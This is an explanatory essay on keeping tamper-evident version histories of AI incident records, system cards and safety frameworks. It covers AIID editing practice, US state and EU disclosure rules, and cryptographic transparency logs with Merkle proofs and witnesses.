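# Tamper-evident version histories for AI incident reports and lab safety disclosures

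## The records in question and how they can be changed

A tamper-evident version history keeps every past version of a document in a form that lets outsiders detect later alteration or deletion. The keeper can still make changes, but they are hard to hide. It is an open question whether documents about AI's harms and dangers should have public histories of this kind, and how strict they should be.

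Most of these documents are web pages or PDFs on servers that their publishers control. A publisher can change the text the day after a researcher counts the incidents in a database or a journalist quotes a company's account of its safety tests. Many changes are routine maintenance, but others would matter a lot to anyone who relied on the old wording. Readers usually can't tell from the page alone that the text has changed.

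### Three kinds of record

Incident databases collect events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. The detailed case below is the AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a tax-exempt organisation. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) write in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the database aims to make similar incidents less likely to recur and is modelled partly on the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that anyone may submit a report and that editors review submissions before publishing them. The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, and credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from all anonymous submitters combined. A very small group therefore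 writes most of the records and can also change them.

Two other collections are often cited alongside it. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that gathers events from the news. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes how the monitor uses language models to sort these events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an open collection with a wider scope that includes job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. It held 1,009 incidents in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

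AIID's founders intended it mainly for corporate product managers, risk officers and engineers, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), but much of its use is now second-hand. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts yearly AIID totals taken from the AI Index, an annual statistical report. MIT runs a language model over AIID's source reports to grade how severe each incident was. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combines records from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor into a set of 1,901 incidents to study what companies disclose. When an AIID editor changes a record, some of these downstream users will pick up the change and others will keep using the old copy.

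A system card is the document in which an AI developer reports a model's evaluations, risks and safeguards, usually at release. The developer's staff write it, sometimes with results from outside testers, and for a leading model it can run past a hundred pages. Researchers, business customers, journalists and officials rely on it because they mostly have no other information about the tests behind a release. The developer hosts the file and is the only one who can change it.

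A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are the best-known examples. Companies also make less formal safety statements in blog posts, letters to officials and pages of commitments. Here too, the company alone writes and keeps the documents, and companies do revise them after publication.

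A company has a motive to soften its own system card or framework because the document is evidence about itself. AIID's editors write about other people's conduct, so any pressure to soften a record comes from outside. Editing a system card changes the public evidence for a past release. When a company edits its framework, it changes a promise, and with it the standard by which outsiders will judge what the company does next.

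### Reports and incident records

AIID has published unusually detailed editing rules. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), now in its second version (October 1, 2026), bases these rules on a distinction between reports and incident records. A *report* is a source document, such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice. An *incident record* (called an "incident ID" in the guide) is the editors' own account of the event. It contains a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and tags for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the AI systems involved.

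One record can have many reports. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 37*, about a recruiting tool that Amazon built and then abandoned, has 34. A later article or lawsuit about the same event becomes another report on the existing record.

The rules for the two layers are nearly opposite. Atherton and McGregor treat entering a report as preserving evidence. Editors may remove menus and advertisements, but they must not paraphrase or "improve" the story, and they record the download date. A stored report is therefore a dated copy of an article that its outlet may since have changed. The incident record, by contrast, belongs to the editors, who are expected to revise it, and it is the layer people count and cite.

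### What editors may change after publication

Nearly every field of an incident record can change. Editors may rewrite the description when new information changes the essential event, the harm or the role of the AI. They may revise tags when a developer or a class of victims becomes known. The date can be unreliable, because editors who can't establish when the harm happened use the date of a lawsuit, failing that the date of the first public report, and failing that the publication date of their first source. Atherton and McGregor list weak dates among the things audits should look for. A more accurate date can move an incident to a different year, which changes the number of incidents counted in each year.

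Incident 37 seems to have been rewritten. An undated developer preview of the page, *Incident 37*, carries the title "Female Applicants Down-Ranked by Amazon Recruiting Tool" and a flat one-line description. The public page is titled "Amazon's Experimental Hiring Tool Allegedly Displayed Gender Bias in Candidate Rankings", and its description is a paragraph that uses "reportedly" several times and includes Amazon's reply that recruiters never relied solely on the tool. The preview is not an official publication, but it looks like an earlier text. If so, the change is defensible, since the editors' rules call for cautious wording about allegations. Still, someone who had cited the blunter title would find a noticeably different claim under the same number.

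Atherton and McGregor also allow editors to reclassify or remove a record if later reporting undermines its premise, for example by showing that a supposed deepfake is genuine footage. The main alternative category is "issue", their term for a harm that has yet to occur or be detected.

Merges are the least obvious kind of change. Companies, people and products each have an entry in a shared list of entities, and duplicates build up ("Acme", "Acme Inc."). To merge two entries, an editor picks one to keep and one to delete. The software then rewrites every reference to the deleted entry to point to the remaining one, and redirects the old page. Editors can't undo this through the ordinary interface. If an editor merges two distinct companies by mistake, Atherton and McGregor advise stopping all editing and preserving the affected IDs, because the repair may require database-level recovery.

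Suppose 14 incidents carry the tag "Acme", 9 carry "Acme Inc.", and 2 of these carry both. After the merge, the surviving page lists 14 + 9 − 2 = 21 incidents. Acme's total has risen by half, although no new incidents have occurred. The new figure is more accurate, but someone comparing the page before and after the merge could easily mistake the correction for a rise in incidents. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers about this and ask them to record the date they took their data.

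Merging two incidents carries a different danger. *Whose Risks Count?* says in its instructions for grouping records that "a wrong merge erases an incident". Its rule is to keep records separate when in doubt and accept some duplicates.

### What an outsider can see of the changes

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to correct errors transparently and not to change the boundary of an incident without an editor's note. They also want a brief note when an editor departs from the rules in a way that affects a date, an attribution or a merge. But notes on chronology, including those that mark a later correction or investigation, are "always optional". Their templates for notes cover the choice of a date, uncertainty about AI involvement, the naming of a harmed person and later developments in the case, but not mistakes by the editors themselves. Whoever made the error therefore decides what correcting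 it "transparently" means.

Incident 37's public page on AIID has a "View History" button next to the ones for adding reports and responses. This is more than many publishers provide, and better than simply overwriting records. But the button alone doesn't establish whether the history goes back to the first version, shows the effects of a merge, or remains available after the record is removed. Atherton and McGregor's table of public views and editor tools omits the history view and lists the database export as the means of "historical comparison."

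These exports, or snapshots, are copies of the database that anyone can download. An older README for the AI Incident Database's code explains how to restore a working database from a snapshot, so a snapshot preserves far more than a set of web pages would. The README also shows that the records are stored in a separate database from the site's code, so the code's public revision history on GitHub does not cover them.

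A snapshot preserves the records as they stood at one moment. By comparing two snapshots, a researcher can work out what changed between them, but not who changed it or why, and the comparison won't reveal an edit that someone made and reversed in between. Snapshots protect well against accident and confusion, but less well against a keeper who wants to hide something, because the organisation that edits the records also produces the snapshots. There is no sign that AIID's editors want to hide anything.

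*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which documents a newer collection of failures by AI agents, also corrects records in place, but it attaches the provenance of each correction. It turns merged references into aliases and never reuses an ID. Its maintainers froze the set of events behind their published analysis on September 5, 2026, and they version later updates separately so that nobody reproducing the results uses the wrong data by accident. These practices don't require cryptography, but maintainers do have to decide in advance that old states of the data are worth keeping.

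### Kinds of change

Arguments about edited documents go wrong when people treat all edits as one thing. Most changes have an honest reason.

| Change | What the keeper does | An honest reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Typo fix | Repairs spelling, punctuation or a link without touching the meaning | The page becomes easier to read and nobody loses information |
| Update | Adds something that happened or came to light after publication | A regulator opened an investigation months after a crash |
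| Correction | Replaces something that was wrong on the day it appeared | An editor tagged the wrong company as the developer |
| Retraction | Withdraws the central claim, normally leaving the text up with a notice | The "AI-generated" video in a record was genuine |
| Removal | Takes text out of public view | The text names a private victim, or gives details that would help an attacker |

A silent edit is a change to a published document made without notice, known in scientific publishing as a stealth correction. Any change in the table can be made silently. This is sensible for typo fixes, because a notice for each one would make the important notices hard to find, but it is harder to defend for changes further down the table. Even a removal can leave a tombstone, a visible entry recording that content was removed, when, by whom and why.

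Updates and corrections can be hard to tell apart. One of the news articles on Amazon's recruiting tool stored in the AI Incident Database ends with a notice that its publisher updated it to include Amazon's statement denying that its recruiters had ever used the tool to evaluate candidates. The change was an update if the statement arrived after publication, but closer to a correction if the first version left readers believing that recruiters had used the tool. The notice doesn't include the date of the change or the earlier text, so readers can't tell which it was.

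Whoever keeps the record decides how to label a change. A company that changes "we will" to "we aim to" in a safety framework may sincerely regard this as tidying the prose, while its critics may regard it as dropping a commitment. Readers who have both versions can judge for themselves, but those who have only a change notice must trust whoever wrote it. If there was no notice, they may not know that there is a change to dispute.

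### Five levels of record-keeping

The stricter ways of keeping old versions depend on the *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma produces a hash with no visible resemblance to the first. No publicly known method can in practice produce a second file that matches a given hash.

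A reader who recorded the hash of a system card in March can check in December whether the file has changed, even without a copy of the original file. The hash won't show what changed. It is also of little use if the only copy of the original hash is on the publisher's own page, because a publisher who replaces the file can replace the hash too.

Record-keeping can then be more or less strict:

1. Overwriting. The new text replaces the old, and nothing public remains of the earlier version.
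2. A changelog, which is the publisher's own dated list of what it changed. Atherton and McGregor keep one for their guide, with a summary of what Version 2 added and no date for Version 1. A changelog can be entirely honest and still omit the change that a particular reader cares about.
3. A full version history, with every past version available for comparison. Bayanat's *Revision History* describes one in a system for documenting human rights violations: the software saves a complete snapshot at each update and displays consecutive versions side by side, though only to users with the right permissions. Whoever runs the store could still alter or drop an old version.
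4. Signed and hashed versions. The publisher computes a hash of each version and signs it with a private cryptographic key. Anyone who saved a signed copy can later prove that the publisher issued that text. The publisher can still leave a version off its list and hope that nobody saved it.
5. A log that outsiders check. The publisher enters each hash in a transparency log, a public list that is append-only (it allows new entries but no alteration or removal of old ones) and whose operator outsiders can test with cryptographic proofs. If the operator later rewrites an entry, anyone who kept an earlier proof can expose the mismatch.

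AIID sits somewhere around the second and third levels because it has optional notes, a history button and snapshots. The ladder is not a strict ranking. A log that contains only hashes can prove that a system card changed but can't show the old text, so many readers would find a plain version history more useful. No level ensures that a statement is true, so even a perfect log can contain false claims.

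There are four positions on how tamper-evident version histories should be and who should keep them. Some people think publishers should keep full histories themselves, because they have every draft and know why each change was made. Others go further and want cryptographic logs that outsiders can check, arguing that a history kept by the publisher is only as reliable as the publisher. A third group wants libraries, researchers and watchdogs to copy the documents without waiting for anyone's cooperation. Opponents of permanent public histories argue that they would preserve errors, private details and dangerous information for good, and would lead companies and editors to publish less.

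## The case for version histories kept by the publisher

The simplest remedy is for the publisher to keep a version history, which needs no cryptography or outsiders. The publisher gives each version of a document a permanent address, and the main address always leads to the newest version. A dated changelog lists the versions in order, gives a reason for each change, and links to comparisons that mark the deleted and added words.

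Suppose a company's safety framework promises a round of tests every three months, and the company decides to test every six months instead. It publishes version 2.2 at a new address and leaves version 2.1, with the old promise, at its original address under a banner linking to the new version. The changelog entry might read, "March 1. We now test every six months, because the full set of tests takes ten weeks to run." A journalist who cited the three-month promise can still link to it, and critics can dispute the reason for the change. If the company had overwritten the page, the journalist's link would now lead to a different promise.

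### Why the publisher is well placed to do it

Storing every version costs almost nothing. A 10-megabyte system card revised 20 times takes up 200 megabytes, about as much as a few minutes of high-definition video. The main expense is the staff time needed to explain the changes, and the law now requires the largest AI developers to do part of that work. An incident database has more records and fewer staff, but its software can save each version automatically, and editors could skip the explanation for typo fixes.

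The publisher also knows why it made each change. An outside copy can show that a sentence disappeared between March and June, but not whether the company abandoned the promise, moved it to another document or discovered it had been wrong. Like AIID's snapshots, outside copies miss short-lived versions.

A written reason also puts the publisher's account of a change on record. If a company describes a dropped commitment as a "clarification", others can quote that claim back to it, which they couldn't do if the company had quietly overwritten the page. Some researchers want scientific journals to log every change to a published paper on similar grounds.

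A publisher that keeps its own version history can also remove material from it. If a system card names a private person by mistake or includes a detail that would help an attacker, the company can delete the passage from every stored version and leave a tombstone marking the removal. This is much harder when outsiders hold the only full history.

### What state laws require in the United States

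The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. Each must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the law's term for a safety framework.

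A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and "a justification for that modification within 30 days". A company can meet this duty by overwriting the old page and adding a paragraph of justification, because these provisions don't require it to keep the old text online or mark what changed. The law also doesn't define "material", so the company is the first to judge whether a change qualifies.

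This is an odd gap, given that the framework is binding. Anyone who wants to know whether a company followed its framework in April needs the text in force in April. The state's attorney general, who enforces the law, can presumably get it, but a customer or a journalist may not be able to.

System cards have even less protection. California law requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and the report can be part of a system card. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. But the 30-day rule applies only to the framework, so a company that rewrites a paragraph of a system card six months after release, without changing the model, has no specific duty to announce or explain the edit.

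SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A changelog entry that passed off a weakened safeguard as a change of wording could plausibly violate this rule. If so, publishing a changelog exposes a company to some legal risk, which makes an honest changelog more credible. The same risk may also lead a cautious legal department to keep the entries vague.

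Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention rule covers information that a company withheld, but not a framework that it published in full and later replaced.

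New York's version is nearly identical on these points. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same 30-day deadline, duty to justify changes and five-year retention of redacted material, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include a large developer's failure to comply with its own framework.

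A New York office might also be able to require public version histories by regulation, without a new statute, an option that California's provisions lack. The New York State Senate text creates the office within the Department of Financial Services and authorises it to consider additional publication requirements, as well as "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". Even the narrower step of having companies send in each framework would mean that someone other than the company held a dated copy.

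Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, adds independent audits. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor each year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result.

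The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency reports, and describes any material deviations. That section requires the developer to publish and justify material changes to its framework, so an auditor would have grounds to compare old and new frameworks. The developer must give the auditor the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including "all unredacted versions of materials published pursuant to this Act". "Versions" most naturally means texts without redactions, though superseded frameworks also seem to qualify as published materials. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking, and may require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

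The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. But the Illinois General Assembly set no retention period for the successive frameworks that the auditor examines.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes another addition, a requirement that developers provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". Software can match structured fields between two reports more reliably than it can match paragraphs in long PDFs, so this format would also help with comparisons, but only for someone who has both reports.

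Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard, because companies will offer their models in all three states. If that is right, the United States is getting a national rule that requires companies to explain material changes to their frameworks but doesn't require them to let readers see what changed.

### What the European code adds

The EU has gone further on changelogs but less far on publication. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a set of commitments that AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security Chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Signing is voluntary, and companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*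 (2025). Meta declined to sign, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The underlying rules have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission is set to begin enforcing them a year later.

Whenever a signatory updates its safety framework, however small the change, it must include a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and the date. The same rule applies to updates to the Model Report, a detailed document in which the company justifies its decision to release a model. The Model Report overlaps with a system card but is separate from it, and is addressed to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

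Companies must update the Model Report when they have reason to think that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. They must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is less than a month away. Such a system produces a regular series of numbered, dated and explained versions.

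The public may see little of the changelog. Signatories give the AI Office access to an updated framework or Model Report within five business days of approving it internally. They publish only a summarised version, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They remove material from this version to protect safeguards and sensitive commercial information. The European Commission text extends this to summaries of updates, but doesn't require the public summary to include the changelog.

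The European retention periods are longer than the American ones. Companies must keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers a wider group of models and comes closest to a true version history, because signatories keep previous versions of their model documentation for the same ten years. But this documentation is for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model, and publishing it is optional.

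If a company approves a materially changed framework on Monday, March 1, 2027, the AI Office should have access to it by March 8, but readers in California and New York may have to wait until March 31. No one has to show the public the text from February on either date.

| Rule | Documents it covers | What must accompany a change | Deadline | Must old versions stay public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
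| California, SB 53 | Large developers' safety frameworks | New text and a justification, if the change is material | 30 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same | 30 days, from January 1, 2027 | No, but the regulator may add publication rules |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | The same, with a yearly audit | 30 days, from January 1, 2028 | No |
| EU Code, Safety and Security Chapter | Frameworks and Model Reports | Changelog, version number and date | Five business days, to the AI Office | No |

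None of these rules binds an independent incident database. They deal with incidents mainly through confidential reports to governments. In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days and may later file an amended report, but these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Signatories to the EU Code file an initial report, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Making a new filing at each stage is a sensible way to handle facts that emerge slowly, and public databases could copy it.

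The EU Code gives a good reason for making companies collect this information early: by the time a company learns of a serious incident, the relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented". It also calls for signatories to consult public incident databases when they assess risks. An editor's change to a database record can therefore affect a company's official risk assessment, so its staff would benefit from knowing which version they read.

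### The auditors promised under the White House accord

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement implements voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

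It is too early to tell whether the auditors will matter for version histories. Under the accord's timetable, companies hire them a month before the standards are due. If the standards cover control over published safety documents, an auditor could confirm that a company's list of versions is complete, and could perhaps act as a witness to it. If they cover only security and testing, the auditor may never look at old system cards.

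A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, but legislators left that requirement out of the final law. Illinois is therefore the only one of the three states where the law requires an auditor to check compliance.

### What companies already do

The leading developers do parts of this voluntarily. Anthropic has the fullest system for a safety framework, a page that lists versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy and provides marked-up comparisons between them. Readers can see the words Anthropic deleted as well as its explanation. Some of its system cards also contain a changelog, so anyone who downloads the file gets the changelog with it.

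OpenAI puts dated update notes on some of its system cards. Google DeepMind has published successive versions of its Frontier Safety Framework as separate documents since May 2024, with blog posts that describe the main changes. Its model cards, a shorter equivalent of system cards, usually show when they were last updated.

These practices differ in how much they let a reader check. A date of last update shows only that an earlier text existed. A changelog inside a system card describes what changed, but readers cannot check the description if the company has replaced the original file. Marked-up comparisons of complete versions are better because readers can see the changes in the text itself. Companies need no new technology to extend this practice from their frameworks to their system cards, where edits to reported test results could matter just as much.

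When a company rewrites a framework from scratch, comparison software marks nearly every line as changed, and a reader can easily miss a dropped commitment among hundreds of moved paragraphs. For a rewrite of that size, the most useful changelog would list each old commitment and whether it was kept, weakened, moved or dropped.

### The publisher writes the list

The main objection is that the company writing the changelog also has a motive to leave changes out. Even an honest writer may describe what the company intended instead of how the text changed. AI companies' changelogs have left out changes that critics thought important.

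Defenders of publisher-kept histories reasonably reply that nobody has to trust a changelog if the full versions are available. Suppose a changelog lists four differences between versions 2.1 and 2.2 but omits a fifth. Anyone can find the fifth by comparing the two files with free software, then publish it. The company then has to explain both the change and the omission, which is usually worse for it than listing the change would have been. Only one careful reader needs to make the comparison, and AI developers have plenty of competitors and critics who would be willing to do it.

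The reply assumes that the stored files are the ones the company originally published. Suppose version 2.1 said "we will" and the company later edits the stored copy to say "we aim to". When it publishes version 2.2 with the same softer wording, the comparison shows no change. The company could also withdraw a version after two days and never add it to the list. In either case the history looks complete, and only a person who saved the original file can show that it isn't.

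A version history kept by the publisher is most trustworthy when many outsiders have saved their own copies of the document. Thousands of people download a leading company's safety framework in the week it appears, so tampering with the stored version would be reckless. An obscure incident record, or an appendix to the system card of a minor model, may have no other copy to check the publisher's version against.

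## The case for cryptographic logs that outsiders can check

A saved copy can expose a rewritten history only if other people accept that the copy is genuine. If a researcher produces the original version 2.1, with its "we will", the company can call the file a forgery or a draft it never published, and nobody else can tell who is right. Advocates of cryptographic logs want people to be able to settle such disputes without trusting either side. They propose that the publisher record a hash of every version in a transparency log on the day of release.

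### From linked time-stamps to public logs

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts from the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to add or remove an entry without leaving traces. Digital files lack this protection. A service could keep a dated copy of every document, but it could then read the documents, would have to store them all and might lose some. Haber and Stornetta solved these problems by having clients send only a hash and keep a signed, dated receipt. A dishonest service could still sign a false date, which was the hardest problem.

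They linked the receipts. Each receipt includes the client's hash, the time, and data from the receipt before it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla submit hashes in that order. Ben's receipt then contains Ana's hash, and Carla's contains Ben's. The service would have to change a receipt that Ben already holds to insert a backdated document between Ana's and Ben's. A sceptic can ask Ben for his receipt, then Carla for hers, and continue along the chain as far as they want.

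Haber and Stornetta acknowledged one remaining attack, in which the service fabricates a false chain so long that even the most suspicious challenger would stop checking before reaching its end. Their second scheme has no central service. The document's hash determines a random set of *k* other clients, and each signs the hash along with the time. If half of all clients are corrupt and *k* is 40, a forger would need to try about a trillion (2^40) hashes to find one that selects only corrupt clients.

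Printing a hash in a newspaper is a simpler defence against false chains. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) proposed this in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, with many hashes combined into one and printed in an advertisement. Libraries in many places would keep the newspaper on microfilm, so nobody could alter every copy. The company Surety put this into practice, and its *Our Technology* describes a weekly hash in *The New York Times*. *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) dates Surety's chain to 1995 and includes photographs from 2018 of Haber with the printed hash.

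In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) designed a log whose operator nobody has to trust. Auditors regularly ask the operator to prove that a given entry is still present and that today's log contains everything in yesterday's. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million could take 800 megabytes of data with the older linked chains, but only 3 kilobytes with their prototype. They caution that "tamper-evidence requires auditing", and their security model assumes at least one auditor whom nobody can corrupt.

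The best-known use of such logs is Certificate Transparency. A certificate is a file used to confirm that an encryption key belongs to a particular website, and anyone who wrongly obtains one can impersonate the site. Public logs let site owners look for certificates they never requested. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published the design in 2013 as RFC 6962. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, formally replaced it, although the IETF classes the newer version as experimental. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data, which would include system cards and incident records.

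### A tree over eight versions

These logs arrange their hashes in a *Merkle tree*, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised for a directory of encryption keys. Suppose a developer has logged eight versions of a system card. The operator starts by computing a *leaf* hash for each version:

`leaf = H(0x00 || data)`

H is the hash function, `||` means "joined to", and `0x00` is a single byte with the value zero. The data could be the whole file, though in practice it is usually a short record that contains the file's hash. The operator then hashes the leaves in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left:

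`node = H(0x01 || left || right)`

Without the different first bytes, someone could present the two hashes that form a node's input as a logged document and get a valid proof for it, even though nobody had entered it in the log.

With L1 to L8 as the leaves, the eight-version tree looks like this:

```
                      R8
                /            \
            Q1-4              Q5-8
           /    \            /    \
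       P1-2     P3-4     P5-6     P7-8
       /  \     /  \     /  \     /  \
      L1  L2   L3  L4   L5  L6   L7  L8
```

The hash at the top, R8, is the *root*. It is 32 bytes long and depends on every byte of all eight versions.

Now suppose a journalist has a copy of version 3 and a trusted copy of R8, and wants to know whether this exact file is in the log. The operator sends an *inclusion proof*, which here consists of three hashes: L4, P1-2 and Q5-8. The journalist computes L3 from the file and then works upward:

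1. P3-4 = H(0x01 || L3 || L4)
2. Q1-4 = H(0x01 || P1-2 || P3-4)
3. R8 = H(0x01 || Q1-4 || Q5-8)

If the result matches the trusted root, version 3 is in the log. The journalist never needs to see the other seven versions.

A *consistency proof* shows whether the log has only grown. Suppose a librarian saved the root when the log had four entries. That root, R4, is the same hash as Q1-4, because the first four leaves form a complete half of the eight-entry tree. The operator needs to send only Q5-8. The librarian computes H(0x01 || R4 || Q5-8) and compares the result with R8. A match shows that the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order, and that all the others come after them.

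The proof is a little longer when the old log isn't a complete half of the new one. The root of a three-entry log is H(0x01 || P1-2 || L3), so someone who holds that root needs four hashes: L3, L4, P1-2 and Q5-8. L3 and P1-2 rebuild the old root, and all four rebuild the new one.

### What happens when someone alters version 3

Suppose the operator helps the developer change "we will" to "we aim to" in version 3. The altered file has a new leaf hash, which changes P3-4, then Q1-4, then the root. L4, P1-2 and Q5-8 stay the same.

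If the operator keeps publishing the old root, R8, the inclusion check fails. Anyone who downloads the altered version 3 and computes the hashes up the tree gets a different root, and no choice of three hashes will make it match.

The operator can instead publish the new root and hope that nobody remembers the old one. The altered file now passes the inclusion check, so a newcomer sees nothing wrong. But the librarian's consistency check fails, because joining R4 to Q5-8 still gives the old R8. To make it give the new root, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash. The journalist's original copy of version 3 would also fail the inclusion check against the new root.

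The librarian can therefore expose the rewriting with 32 bytes and no copy of any system card. The tree reduces how much data outsiders need to keep, but if nobody had kept an earlier root or file, the operator's rewriting would have gone undetected.

### How the proofs scale

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of eight entries needs three hashes, and a log of a million needs about 20, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. A consistency proof for a log of that size needs at most one more hash, or 672 bytes in total, according to the formula in Laurie and colleagues.

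This matters for a log that many developers share, or for an incident database that logs every edit to every record. It matters little for one system card, since anyone can check all eight versions directly. In the earlier example, an AIID editor merges the tags "Acme" and "Acme Inc.", and the software rewrites nine incident records at once. A log would hold nine new entries from the same minute, so a reader could work out that Acme's total had jumped because of an edit.

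### Checkpoints and split views

Readers can't be expected to find a trustworthy root on their own, so the operator regularly issues a *checkpoint*, a signed statement of the log's size and root hash at one moment. The signature stops the operator from disowning the root later. If no consistency proof can connect two signed checkpoints, they are evidence of misconduct that anyone, including a court, can verify.

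But an operator can still cheat by showing different logs to different people, which is called a *split view*. For example, it could keep two logs that share their first seven entries. In the log it shows a regulator, the eighth entry is a system card with a full account of a failed test. In the log it shows customers, the eighth entry omits the failure. Each group gets valid proofs and consistent checkpoints for years. This is a modern form of Haber and Stornetta's false chain. Laurie and colleagues concede that it defeats their auditing mechanism and leave the remedy to other work.

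The customers and the regulator could catch the operator by comparing checkpoints, but they may never think to do so. A *witness* does the comparing for everyone. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* describes how a witness receives each new checkpoint with a consistency proof, and countersigns only if the log extends the last checkpoint that the witness signed. Readers then reject any checkpoint that lacks enough countersignatures. Running a witness takes few resources because it doesn't read the entries and stores only one checkpoint per log.

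The number of countersignatures a log requires affects how many dishonest witnesses it can tolerate. *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a small public directory of encryption keys that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda built as a demonstration. The directory requires signatures from two of three named witnesses. Any two groups of *k* witnesses out of *n* have at least 2*k* − *n* members in common, so two pairs out of three share at least one. If there are two conflicting histories, an honest shared witness will refuse to sign the second. A dishonest one can sign both, while each of the other two honestly signs the only history it has seen, so both histories get the required two signatures.

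One of the three witnesses in the demonstration belongs to Geomys, Valsorda's organisation, which also runs the directory. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but an AI developer that ran its own log and supplied one of three witnesses could create a split view without an accomplice. Requiring three witnesses out of four would prevent this, because any two groups of three share at least two members, and only one of those could be the developer's.

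A looser rule makes more work for the people who check the log. Valsorda gives the example of a log that needs signatures from only three of ten witnesses. Three honest witnesses could then sign one history while three others sign a different one. The people checking the log must therefore see signatures from at least eight witnesses to be sure of sharing at least one with any group of three.

Witnesses also can't vouch for a log's history before they started checking it. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that builds such logs, pointed out that a single countersignature might be the witness's first. Even a first countersignature shows that the witness has seen the log in its present state and would notice if the operator later erased part of it.

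### What each party has to do

A *monitor* is anyone who checks a log's new entries for problems. Valsorda compares a log without monitors to backups that nobody has tried to restore. For AI documents, a monitor might notice that a developer had logged a new version of a system card nine months after release without announcing it, or had skipped from version 4 to version 6. Monitors would also download the documents from the developer's website and check that each matched its newest log entry.

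| Party | What it has to do | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Log each version before release and attach the proof to the document | Readers rely on text that has no entry |
| Log operator | Issue checkpoints and give entries and proofs to anyone who asks | Outsiders can't check the log, though they can see that the operator is refusing |
| Witness | Remember the last checkpoint and sign only consistent ones | The operator can show different histories to different people |
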